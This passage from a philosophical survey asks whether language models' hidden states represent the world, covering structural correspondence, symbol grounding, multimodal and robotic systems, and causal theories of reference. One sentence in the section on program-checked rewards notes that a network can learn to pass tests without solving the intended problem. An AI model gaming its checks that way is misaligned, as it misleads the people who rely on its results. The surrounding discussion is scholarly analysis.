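Independent evidence supports this explanation for geography. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan estimated how similar the contexts of the names of the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text. Without using a modern language model, they produced a map from these similarities that correlated with the cities' longitudes and latitudes. Writers also state many locations and dates outright, so a network doesn't have to infer all of them from which names occur together.

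If text already mirrors the structure of colour and space, a sceptic can say that hidden states represent only patterns of word use. The fact that the structure was learned from text does not settle the question, since a map drawn entirely from sailors' reports can still represent a coast. It would help to study cases where word use and perception diverge, such as "red" and "green", which often occur together in writing about traffic lights and Christmas although the colours look very different. Abdou and colleagues found that the match with perceived colour depended partly on how often a colour word occurs in fixed phrases, which suggests that habits of writing affect the hidden states.

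Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds do not show whether a network learned the relations as facts about directions or as patterns in the use of direction words, because rotation preserves the relations in both cases. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that measures of how two sets of states vary together also cannot rule out disjunctive contents, such as "this colour or this use of its name".

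## When a structural correspondence counts as a representation

The layout of BERT's hidden states for colour words matches the structure of the colours themselves, but it also matches people's habits of writing about colours. On one influential view, the states represent whichever of these structures the network exploits. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* develops this view into a theory of content. A system exploits a structural correspondence when its processing is sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and when the match between those relations and something else explains why the system succeeds at a task.

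Place cells in a rat's brain are the standard example. Each place cell fires most when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. Williams cites several models of navigation in which the rat uses these connections to plan a route before it moves.

In a simplified version, a rat can reach food through place A or by a longer route through B and then C. Activity spreads from the cell for the food's location, crossing one connection at a time. It reaches the cell for A after one step and the cell for B after two, so the rat heads for A. If someone builds a wall between A and the food but the connection between their cells remains, the same process leads the rat to a dead end. The rat's success thus depends on how well the connections match the maze.

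Differences in colour between neurons are the standard example of a structural correspondence that is not a representation. Neurons might vary slightly in hue, and under some mapping these differences could match relations among nearby objects. But nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so the differences represent nothing. Williams adds a case in which the brain does respond to the internal relation, which is the distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain. These distances might happen to match those among asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog survives, so the match explains nothing about its behaviour.

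The colour spaces of language models could fail the first test. Shea reports that the psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks the brain computes with the relations among its representations of places but not with those among its representations of colours. BERT might not compute with the relations among its colour states either, since their match with perceived colours does not show that any later layer uses the distances among them.

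### From a country to its capital

Williams first asks whether a language model's processing is sensitive to relations among its internal states. The best evidence he finds comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT2-Medium the capital of France as an example, then asked it for the capital of Poland. They decoded the hidden state after each layer as though that layer were the last, to see which word the model would produce at that point. The leading word was "Poland" until the feed-forward network in layer 19 added a vector to the hidden state, after which it was "Warsaw".

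In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, the state for "Poland" might be (2, 1) and the state for "Warsaw" (2, 4), so the added vector is (0, 3). If the same vector leads from any country to its capital, adding it to the state for "China", say (5, 1), should give a state that produces "Beijing".

To test this, Merullo and colleagues needed a text that would lead the network to say "China" without any hint about capitals. They used nonsense that repeated the words "table mug free China". They then replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish example. On average, the right capital rose from about tenth place among the possible next words to about third. They ran the same test with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense:

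| Task | Right word came first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the 37% of cases that failed mostly involve countries that the training text seldom mentions, whose capitals the network never learned well. In these cases the country's name usually stayed in first place, but sometimes a wrong city replaced it, such as Vienna for Armenia. If this explanation is right, the failures do not count much against the mechanism. It matters more that the right capital came first only about a fifth of the time, which suggests that the vector contributes part of the answer and other parts of the network normally supply the rest.

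The mechanism is also limited to one-to-one relations. This makes sense because adding the same vector to two different points gives two different points, so no single vector could take both "France" and "Poland" to exactly the same state for "Europe". The mechanism did not seem to play a role when the answer was already in the text and the network only had to copy it.

The experiment shows that a particular step in the space of hidden states affects the output. Williams speculates that the network might also work out the step from "France" to "Paris" before applying it to "Poland", but he does not say how. He also warns that a network could be sensitive to such steps without being sensitive to distances. Søgaard takes the same experiment as evidence that language models actively use the geometry that matches perceptual and physical spaces. The experiment does not support so strong a claim,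 since those matches mostly concern distances.

### If Poland moved its capital

The second question is whether the network succeeds *because* its states match the world, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the language model, and it keeps answering "Warsaw" too.

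| Task | "Warsaw" before the move | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Poland | success | failure |
| Predict the next word | success | success |

The network now fails if its task is to name the capital, because its states no longer match the facts, but this mismatch does not hurt its performance if its task is to predict text.

A network trained only to predict text may still represent more than text. It might predict what people will write by keeping track of the facts. For example, when continuing a story in which someone bad at geography names a country's capital, it might start from the real capital and adjust its answer to a plausible mistake. But it might instead rely directly on which names occur together.

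Williams proposes an experiment to decide whether a network exploits the correspondence between its hidden states and the world or the one between its hidden states and patterns of words. The experiment requires cases where the two structures differ. For example, he suggests that "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers would adjust the hidden states to match the real capitals more closely, then separately adjust them to match the patterns of words. The structure whose adjustment improves the network's performance more is the better candidate for the one it exploits. For a network trained only on text, performance means assigning a high probability to the words people actually write.

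An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Williams describes, comes close to this. They trained probes to find latitude and longitude in the hidden states of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Then they moved the states for cities towards or away from the positions that fit the true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while moving them closer helped only a little. Chen and colleagues suggest that there was little room for improvement.

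Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and because they did not test a rival structure based on word use. A drop in performance is also weaker evidence than a gain, because disturbing a hidden state can lower performance for reasons unrelated to geography.

### What training selects for

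Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine its task. Frogs have kept the habit of snapping at small dark moving things because those things were usually flies, which fed them. Catching food is therefore the task, and a frog that catches a pellet has failed at it. Shea calls an outcome like catching food a task function. The system must produce the outcome reliably, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Evolution, learning or the organism's own survival must also have stabilised the outcome, or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

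When a language model learns to predict text, each adjustment to the model depends on the probability it gave to the word that came next. A false sentence in the training text has the same effect as a true one. Williams concludes that this training selects for probable continuations, which are often true only because people often write what is true. Training on human ratings is different because raters may reject an answer for being false. Williams argues that the truth of the model's answers then helps explain why it answers as it does.

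Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion. They hold that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, has the function of carrying that information, and guides the system's behaviour by means of it. A state gets its function from its history, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so helped earlier animals survive. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one. Training then makes the chosen answers more probable and the others less so. The internal states that help the network give true answers survive, and so acquire the function of tracking the facts. They keep this function even when the network makes mistakes, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood.

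A real judge who has not heard about the move to Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", and training will reinforce that answer. Training depends on the judges' preferences, so the facts affect it only through what the judges know. One could therefore say that the network's task is to give answers people *think* are true, rather than answers that are true. The two tasks usually lead to the same answers, but they differ in which answers count as mistakes.

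Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a different objection, from Grindrod, who finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should decide whether a network's states are about anything, even though most of the network's abilities come from learning to predict text. They reply that performance and content are separate, since even simple organisms have states with content. This is a fair reply, but Shea wanted content to explain a system's success, and it does little to explain a network's success if the network can do almost as well before its states acquire content. The view also implies that two identical networks with different histories could differ in what they represent.

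More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. Its hidden states encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When researchers edited the hidden state to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to match the new board.

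They accept that games are a special case because of their strict rules. Othello also differs from the case of Poland because the list of moves completely determines the board, whereas Poland's capital can change while the text stays the same. A network that tracks the board therefore does well by any standard, and its success cannot show whether its states are about the board or are a useful summary of the moves.

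The appeal to history also overlooks what the designers intended. Søgaard notes that a language model's function is ambiguous, because it is trained to predict words but people also select models for their abilities. Under Shea's definition, deliberate design can establish a task. If a company trains a network on text so that it will answer questions correctly, giving correct answers may be part of the network's task even before anyone rates them.

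### Training on outcomes that a program can check

Many current language models also undergo reinforcement learning in which a program checks the results, so the reward does not depend on whether a human judge finds the answer convincing. The program might test code that the network wrote, or compare the network's answer to a mathematical problem with the correct one.

For code, the reward depends on what happens when a computer runs it. A programming error gets no reward, however often it occurs in the training text. Unlike text prediction, this reward separates success from probability. It also supports the claim that training selects for a fact, rather than someone's opinion of it, better than human ratings do.

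Checking against a stored answer is less direct. If Poland moved its capital but a quiz still listed Warsaw, the grading program would continue to reward "Warsaw". Even when a program tests what code does, a network can learn to pass the tests without solving the intended problem, and this still counts as success under the training standard. The facts that such training rewards are also mostly about programs and numbers. The training might give a network states that represent the value of a variable, but it provides little reason to think that the network's states for "chest" represent chests.

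In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots trained on images, language and records of movements. Some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular result in its surroundings.

### Better matches and better performance

Søgaard thinks language models already meet Shea's conditions. They rely on relations among their states to draw inferences, and their success depends on drawing the right inferences about things in the world. He also cites studies in which language models did better on various tasks when their internal structure was closer to that of a knowledge base or of models for other languages. The structure results from learning to predict words and helps the models predict them, so it is not an accident.

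This makes a coincidence like the one with the asteroids unlikely. But the networks could still be relying on patterns of word use, because other languages and knowledge bases both reflect what people write. The studies also don't show whether the match causes the better performance, since more training text could improve both. Williams's experiment would test this by changing the match while keeping the rest of the network the same.

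### Whether the choice of content is pragmatic

Even a complete account of a system's history may leave several candidates for what its states represent. When a frog sees a fly, a cell in its visual system responds to something that is a fly, a small dark moving thing and a nutritious flying object. Shea chooses between these candidates by asking which correlation gives an *unmediated* explanation of the frog's success. This favours nutritious flying objects over small dark moving things, because an explanation based on small dark things must add that they are usually nutritious to show why catching them helps the frog.

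Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that this preference belongs to the theorist. All three correlations are real, and the frog relies on them equally. Once we decide that the task is to get food, the explanation that mentions food is simpler and clearer, but Egan thinks our preference for simple explanations cannot determine what a cell represents. She accepts that the internal structures exist and explain behaviour. Their content, in her view, is a convenient gloss, and a scientist could state all the same facts by describing how the structures correlate with things outside.

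Shea replies that the choice depends on causes. Suppose a rat finds food after setting off from a place that happens to have a black dot on the floor. The rat's place cell correlates with both the place and the dot, but the rat reached the food because of where it started, not because of the dot. Likewise, being black does not make a fly nourishing. Shea admits that causes may not be enough to choose between *fly* and *flying nutritious object*. He also denies that correlations could replace content entirely, since they do not explain why some outcomes count as successes.

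His reply is convincing for the dot, but it helps less with language models. People wrote that Warsaw is the capital because it is, and the network learned the answer from those sentences. So both the fact and the pattern of words caused what the network learned. Choosing between them requires deciding how far back along the causal chain to go, and here Egan's suspicion that the theorist's interests play a part is harder to dismiss.

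Mace and Roskies say in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan's 2025 book still combines realism about the vehicles of representation with a pragmatic view of their content. Heemskerk defends the explanatory role of content against Egan in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a language model represents some property:

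- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can also misrepresent the property.

Researchers can use probes to test whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, and interventions to test whether the network uses that information. For the intervention, Harding suggests altering the pattern and checking whether performance drops on a chosen measure. Powerful probes and mappings still call for caution, because they may supply structure that the activations lack.

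*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* applies all three criteria to a network that takes two pairs of items and determines whether the items match in both pairs or differ in both. Suppose the second pair consists of faces, and one part of the network normally indicates whether their expressions are the same. That part carries the information, and the network's correct output depends on it. If it indicates "same" for two different expressions and the network then gives the wrong answer, we can naturally say that this part misrepresents the faces and that the misrepresentation explains the error.

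Researchers can look for such cases in a language model by finding wrong answers that match a wrong value in the hidden states. They can also create them, as Li and colleagues did when they spliced together hidden states for beakers and T5 continued as though both were empty. But these count as misrepresentations only if the states are supposed to describe the beakers in the text. When a probe's output disagrees with the researcher's label, the network may have made a mistake, the probe may have misread the state, or the state may represent something else.

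Yetman omits the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. He also objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. Harding lets researchers stipulate the task, which is enough for many experiments. Williams wants a task that does not depend on anyone's interpretation, because "Warsaw" can be a mistake for one task and the right answer for another even when every number in the network is the same. To find that task, researchers need to know what training rewarded, which no probe or intervention on the finished network can measure directly.

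## Whether links to perception and action are required

Training can reward a text-only language model for writing true sentences about chests, but it never involves opening one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks words mean something to a system only if the system can recognise and handle some of the things they refer to. Some philosophers think a system can refer to things without sensing them or acting on them.

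### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In 1990 Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one word leads only to other words, so the learner never learns what any of them means. Harnad used the example to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how symbols that a system manipulates by their shapes could have meaning for the system itself, and not just for people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that vectors face the same problem, because relating a vector to other vectors does not connect it to the world.

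In Harnad's solution, a system first forms copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sense organs. It then learns which features of these patterns distinguish one category from another, which Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to do. Finally, it attaches names to the categories and combines the names into descriptions. Someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra the first time they see one.

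Most words can therefore get their meaning indirectly. Suppose a dictionary defines "key" as a thing that opens a lock, "lock" as a thing that a key opens, and "chest" as a box with a lock. A reader who knows only "thing", "open" and "box" can't work out these words, because "key" and "lock" are defined in terms of each other. But a reader who has also handled a lock and learned its name can work out the other two. Harnad (2023) reports in *Vector Grounding?* that about 1,000 words learned directly would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

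This result shows that some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, but not that the other source has to be perception. Text also contains stories in which keys go missing and locks jam, and according to conceptual role semantics, such uses contribute to meaning. Harnad would reply that these are only more words, though he accepts that a language model could understand what it says if it were also an autonomous robot that dealt with the world about as well as a person does over a lifetime.

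### Five meanings of "grounding"

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding. Applied to the word "chest", they are:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The state for "chest" and actual chests |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | The state for "chest" and a visual image of a chest |
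| Relational | A representation and other linguistic representations | "Chest" and "lid" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations of a word | They agree that "chest" means the furniture, not the body part |
| Epistemic | A representation and a store of information | "Chest" and an entry in an inventory |

A company that says it has "grounded" a chatbot in its product database is making a different claim from a philosopher who says the chatbot's words refer to products.

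Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. They consider sensorimotor grounding insufficient, because it connects one representation to another and leaves open what connects the second to the world. They also consider it unnecessary, because a link to the world can be indirect. They note that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and instruments. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a text-only language model can have such indirect links too, and training for factual accuracy can give its states the function of tracking the facts.

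The example of quarks shows that a particular word can have meaning without a direct link to perception or action, which Harnad accepts. But people who talk about quarks have seen and touched many other things, so the example doesn't show that a system's words could have meaning if none of them had direct links. That claim depends on the theory of functions.

The argument about sufficiency also leaves out part of what Harnad means. He requires the ability to recognise and manipulate apples themselves, which is more than a link between the word "apple" and an internal image. But this ability doesn't settle whether a robot that also picks out wax apples has made a mistake or has an internal state that just means *apple-shaped thing*. Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that it is a mistake if training preserved the state because it helped the robot find real apples, and Harnad needs a similar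 kind of answer.

### Learning from the world or from text

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts the five distinctions but denies that training on text can provide referential grounding. Theories that explain content by a history of selection became credible by explaining cases such as the frog. A frog that represents a fly also needs to eat it, and natural selection acted on its ancestors' interactions with real flies.

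Training selects a language model for producing suitable language, but the human raters, not the model, have the contact with the world that makes an answer right or wrong. Cojocariu concludes that the network gets its connection to the world from the raters.

He also distinguishes being coupled to something from having it as a distant cause. The frog's cell stops firing if the fly disappears. Real fires helped cause the text that a language model was trained on, but putting out a fire changes nothing in the network. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. The settlers soon associate "outside" with deadly conditions, but the model keeps recommending that people step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

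The example shows that a text-only network can become out of date. But settlers who lost contact with Earth would also keep thinking of its cities as they were, and their outdated beliefs would still be about those cities. Cojocariu likens language models to an AI-generated picture of a cat that never existed. That comparison is less fair to them, since he grants that real fires are among the causes of a language model's states.

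Borrowed standards may not be a problem in themselves. A sheepdog's brain can represent sheep even though the farmer judges which dogs herd well enough to breed. But the dog can also see the sheep, so the comparison doesn't answer Cojocariu's point about contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière still have to defend the claim that a long chain through other people's words provides enough contact.

His position also has a drawback. He holds that no test in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words. If he is right, better answers from a text-only language model could never be evidence that its words refer to anything.

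### What people do with words

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) use the ways people use words to argue for linking word meaning to perception and action. For example, someone at dinner notices food on a knife and says "That knife is dirty." Another person fetches a clean one, and the first says "I was hoping for a butter knife." To take part in this exchange, people have to recognise a knife, put a wish into words, and act on a request. They also have to understand how "butter" changes the meaning of "knife".

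Lake and Murphy think that a word points to a concept, which perception and movement connect to the world. In a text-only system, the vector for "knife" may be close to those for "blade" and "sharp", but these are related only to other words. The vectors would not let someone label a knife on the table. The system also could not carry out the instruction "Pick up the knife carefully" without a connection between "handle" and a part of the knife in front of it.

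Lake and Murphy present their argument as an account of what a theory of *human* word meaning must explain, and as such it is persuasive. It is less clear that a system without these abilities has no meanings at all. A paralysed person cannot fetch the knife but knows what "knife" means. Lake and Murphy could reply that this person still has the concept that would guide the action. The question is then whether a network could acquire that concept from text.

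Embodied accounts of concepts give a reason to think that meaning requires links to perception and action. According to Lawrence Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbol systems, thinking about a knife involves partly re-creating the brain states that occur when a person sees or uses one. If concepts are built from perception and action, a system that has never perceived or acted lacks the material for them.

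In *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (2004), Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller used brain scans and found that reading words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" activated areas next to or overlapping those that people use to move the tongue, fingers and feet. But Mahon and Caramazza (2008) pointed out that this activity might spread to the motor areas after the brain has understood the word, just as a dog can salivate at a bell without needing saliva to recognise it. The scans therefore fit Barsalou's theory but do not show that movement is part of what "kick" means.

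### Thought without senses

David Chalmers rejects the general requirement in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He considers the possibility of a pure thinker, a being that can think but has never had any senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air who could not see anything or feel his own limbs, and held that the man would still know that he existed. Chalmers argues that a pure thinker could also think about subjects such as logic and mathematics. If so, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think or understand, though this doesn't show that any language model does.

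The argument works better for some words than for others. A pure thinker could plausibly have the concepts of *seven* and *and*, since these depend little on what the world contains. For "chest", it might form a description of something that stands in certain relations to other things. Newman's objection then applies again, because many different things could stand in relations with that structure.

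A language model also differs from Avicenna's floating man. It receives a great deal of input as text, but it has to learn its concepts, whereas the man can think from the start. Even if a mind without senses is possible, it does not follow that training on text could produce one.

### A few links to a large theory

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman thinks Harnad's approach revives an old mistake, the view that all concepts come from experience. Scientific terms like "neutrino" get most of their meaning from their places in a theory. People don't learn them by looking at examples and noticing what they have in common. The structure of the theory limits what its terms could refer to, and a few links to observation and experiment narrow the possibilities further. Sloman calls this symbol tethering, in contrast to symbol grounding.

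In model-theoretic terms, a link to perception or action can separate an interpretation from its isomorphic copies by directly fixing what a term applies to. Adding sentences to a theory cannot separate them.

For example, suppose a network has twelve hidden states, one for each month, and a researcher wants to know which is which. There are 479,001,600 ways to pair the states with the months. If the pairing has to preserve the relation *next to* around the yearly cycle, only 24 remain, by the same reasoning as for the ring of four seasons. Tethering one state to January leaves two pairings, and tethering another to February leaves one. Without the structure, it would take eleven tethers to single out one pairing, so the structure determines most of the pairing, as Sloman says.

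Putnam would again object that, even if January and February are linked to perception or action, *next to* could be reinterpreted along with the other months. The relation therefore needs such a link too, perhaps through experience of one month following another. A few links may be enough, but some have to be for relations.

Harnad and Sloman agree that most words need no direct link to the world, but they disagree about the order in which meaning develops. On Harnad's view, a system begins with words for things it can recognise and builds on them, so a text-only language model has not started. On Sloman's view, a system could learn a rich structure first and connect it to the world later. A text-only language model might then have completed much of the task, though it would still need something to connect its structure to the world.

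### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who are blind from birth have learned colour words without seeing colours. In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 such people and two sighted groups of 20 and 35. They asked participants to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour, among other tasks. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially about everything except colour.

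The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants had often worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. If they had instead remembered what others told them, they should have done best on the features that are easiest to describe. But blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words.

A later study, *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), distinguished knowledge of particular facts from general understanding. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. The two groups also gave similar explanations, for instance that a stop sign's colour has a purpose, and made similar predictions about objects the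 researchers had invented.

These results count against the idea that each word needs its own link to the relevant sense. A person who has never seen yellow can use the word "yellow" to refer to the color and reason well about it. The results do not show that a system can do without senses entirely, because the participants could hear, touch and move. Harnad argues that blind people ground what others tell them in their own direct experience, not the speaker's.

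Language models are better placed than blind people to learn the colours of particular things, because text contains many statements such as "bananas are yellow". The general understanding of colour that blind people have is harder to explain by memory. A network that made the same predictions as blind people about invented objects would therefore provide better evidence of understanding than one that listed the colours of fruit.

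### Ratings of sensory and motor features

Xu and colleagues compared language models with people more directly in *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025). They asked models, including versions of GPT and Google's models, to rate about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two studies, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, as well as how much people experience it through each sense or through actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot.

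The models' ratings were most similar to people's for features unrelated to the senses or movement, less similar for sensory features, and least similar for motor features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision.

One would expect this pattern if text conveys some aspects of experience better than others. The comparison with image-trained networks also supports this explanation, although those networks were newer and differed in other ways. Systems that learn from movement would be a natural next test, since the gap was widest for movement.

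Conclusions about reference are harder to draw. Someone who has never ridden a horse may give an unusual rating for how much riding involves the legs, yet still refer to riding when they use the word "riding". The ratings measure how closely a network's description of experience matches the average person's. They show that the text-trained networks had missed something about human concepts, but not that the networks' words failed to refer to anything.

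### Systems that take in images

Many current systems accept pictures as well as text. They use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. In one design, used by OpenAI's CLIP, training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. In another, developers leave a trained language model unchanged and learn a mapping from the image encoder's vectors into the language model's vector space.

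Lake and Murphy tested an early image-captioning system. Its training data included about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, each with five captions. The system correctly described cats lying in a suitcase, but it mistook a car with an open bonnet for a car with a suitcase on top. They also showed an image classifier pictures of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. Among 1,000 possible labels, "umbrella" had a median rank of 181 and a best rank of 42.

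Lake and Murphy concluded that associating words with visual patterns is not enough, because pictures do not directly show what things are for. Current systems handle unusual scenes far better, so earlier systems' mistakes on them are weak evidence about what such systems can learn. Lake and Murphy also considered the reply that text might supply this knowledge of purposes. Their results counted against that reply at the time, but it now looks more plausible.

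Better descriptions do not settle whether the encoder supplies reference. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) argues that it does not, because a match between two vector spaces is only a resemblance between structures. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly say that mapping an image encoder into a language model adds sensorimotor grounding, but that any referential grounding comes from the language model. They are doubtful about CLIP because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions.

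Their doubt about CLIP fits awkwardly with the rest of their theory. They argue that predicting text can sometimes select for states that track the situation behind the text. A picture of a dog and the caption "a dog on a sofa" also have a common cause, the scene with the dog. Tracking what is in the scene would be a good way to match them, so similar reasoning should apply to CLIP.

The source of the images also matters. If researchers match a stored set of image vectors with a stored set of word vectors, the image vectors are only a second structure, and Putnam's questions apply to both. If a camera is running, the chest in front of it helps cause the image vector, and the vector changes when someone removes the chest. Cojocariu finds this kind of coupling in the frog. Feedback on answers about the images can then rule out interpretations that text alone leaves open. A system that had swapped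 "chest" and "apple" would call the apple a chest, and training would correct it.

An encoder can thus provide a causal link to things as well as a structure to match. The link does not determine exactly what the system represents, because the same vector also responds to a photograph of a chest or to certain arrangements of brown pixels. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore also require a history in which tracking the chest led to success. Whether a system has such a history depends on how people trained it, so the presence or absence of an encoder is not enough to show whether it does.

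### Systems that act

Action can give a network another way to succeed or fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast two kinds of robot. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, which separate software carries out. The language model does not learn from what happens to the robot, so its states are no better connected to the world than before. In systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, developers train one network to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of training can preserve states because those states help a robot to act.

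The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because RT-2 and OpenVLA learned mainly by imitating recorded movements. They were trained to match what a demonstrator did, much as a text network is trained to match what a writer wrote. The demonstrators had usually succeeded, but the networks' own successes and failures played no part in the training. A robot that adjusted its behaviour after dropping things would provide a clearer contrast.

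Hill and colleagues (2020) built a system closer to this in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*. Their agent moved around a simulated room, where it looked at unfamiliar objects and received sentences such as "This is a dax." The objects then changed places, and training rewarded the agent for correctly following an instruction such as "Pick up a dax." Because the agent's success depended on perceiving the object, learning its name and acting on it, its states for "dax" are plausibly about the object on a theory based on selection, though the object exists only in the simulation.

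Language models that use software tools are in a similar position within a computer. An agent that deletes a file and then checks whether it is gone can detect and change the thing that its word "file" refers to. This gives it no comparable access to chests. Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to the whole combination of model, memory and tools, or to a process that extends over many steps.

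Bender and Koller's argument does not apply directly to these systems, because it assumes that a learner receives only linguistic form. Harnad's objection weakens as systems become able to recognise and handle more things, although he would still ask for a robot with nearly the full range of human abilities. Cojocariu's objection does not weaken in the same way, because he holds that organisms form their connection to the world through a series of encounters that matter to them. Training a network on large batches of images would not produce that connection. A robot that learned one object at a time from its own mistakes would partly meet his condition, but it would have nothing at stake comparable to a frog's hunger. Cojocariu would have to show why *reference*, as opposed to experience or concern, requires such a stake.

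## Reference through speakers and causal chains

People often refer to things they have never seen or touched. Someone who has read one sentence about a mathematician can ask when he lived, and the question is about him because other people passed on his name. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how the speaker got the name. If they are right, a text-only language model might refer to things through the people who wrote its training text.

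### Twin Earth and chains of use

Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet identical to Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before modern chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and their counterpart on Twin Earth would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, add that when chemists later found that water is H₂O, they made a discovery and did not change the word's meaning.

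Putnam also noted that many people can't tell elms from beeches. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", the remark is false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when they use it. Putnam's explanation is that people defer to experts about such words.

Saul Kripke made a similar argument about names. On an older view, a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen give the counterexample of a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about Giuseppe Peano. The sentence credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, but Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel.

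In Kripke's account, someone first fixes what a name refers to by pointing to the bearer or giving a description. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. Luke refers to Peano because he got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano.

### Inheriting reference from text

If ants happened to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand, nobody would have said anything, whereas Luke did say something. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's message. They reply to the argument that a network trained only on strings of symbols can't produce words that refer by pointing out that the strings came from people who were using them to refer. They argue that this history gives the words their referents whether or not the network has access to it, just as "Peano" refers when Luke uses it even though he has no access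 to the name's history.

This partly avoids Bender and Koller's objection, because the words in a text could refer to things even if, as they argue, nobody could learn from text alone which things those are.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether language models' words refer depends on whether the models belong to a community of speakers, which they leave open. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to converse through it and asks people to let him out. Most of us would say that he has joined our community and can refer to Peano. The example is persuasive that someone so isolated can join, but Izzy also wants to leave the chamber, and it is less clear that a system without wants or intentions could join in the same way.

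The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever try to remove such mental requirements. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that theories of reference designed for people need changes before anyone applies them to AI. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of the information that a network associates with "Peano" comes from Peano, the name denotes him, even if a few authors confused him with Gödel.

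### Whether a link in the chain needs intentions

Kripke added the condition that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has left the old chain and started a new one. If language models have no intentions, they seem unable to join a chain.

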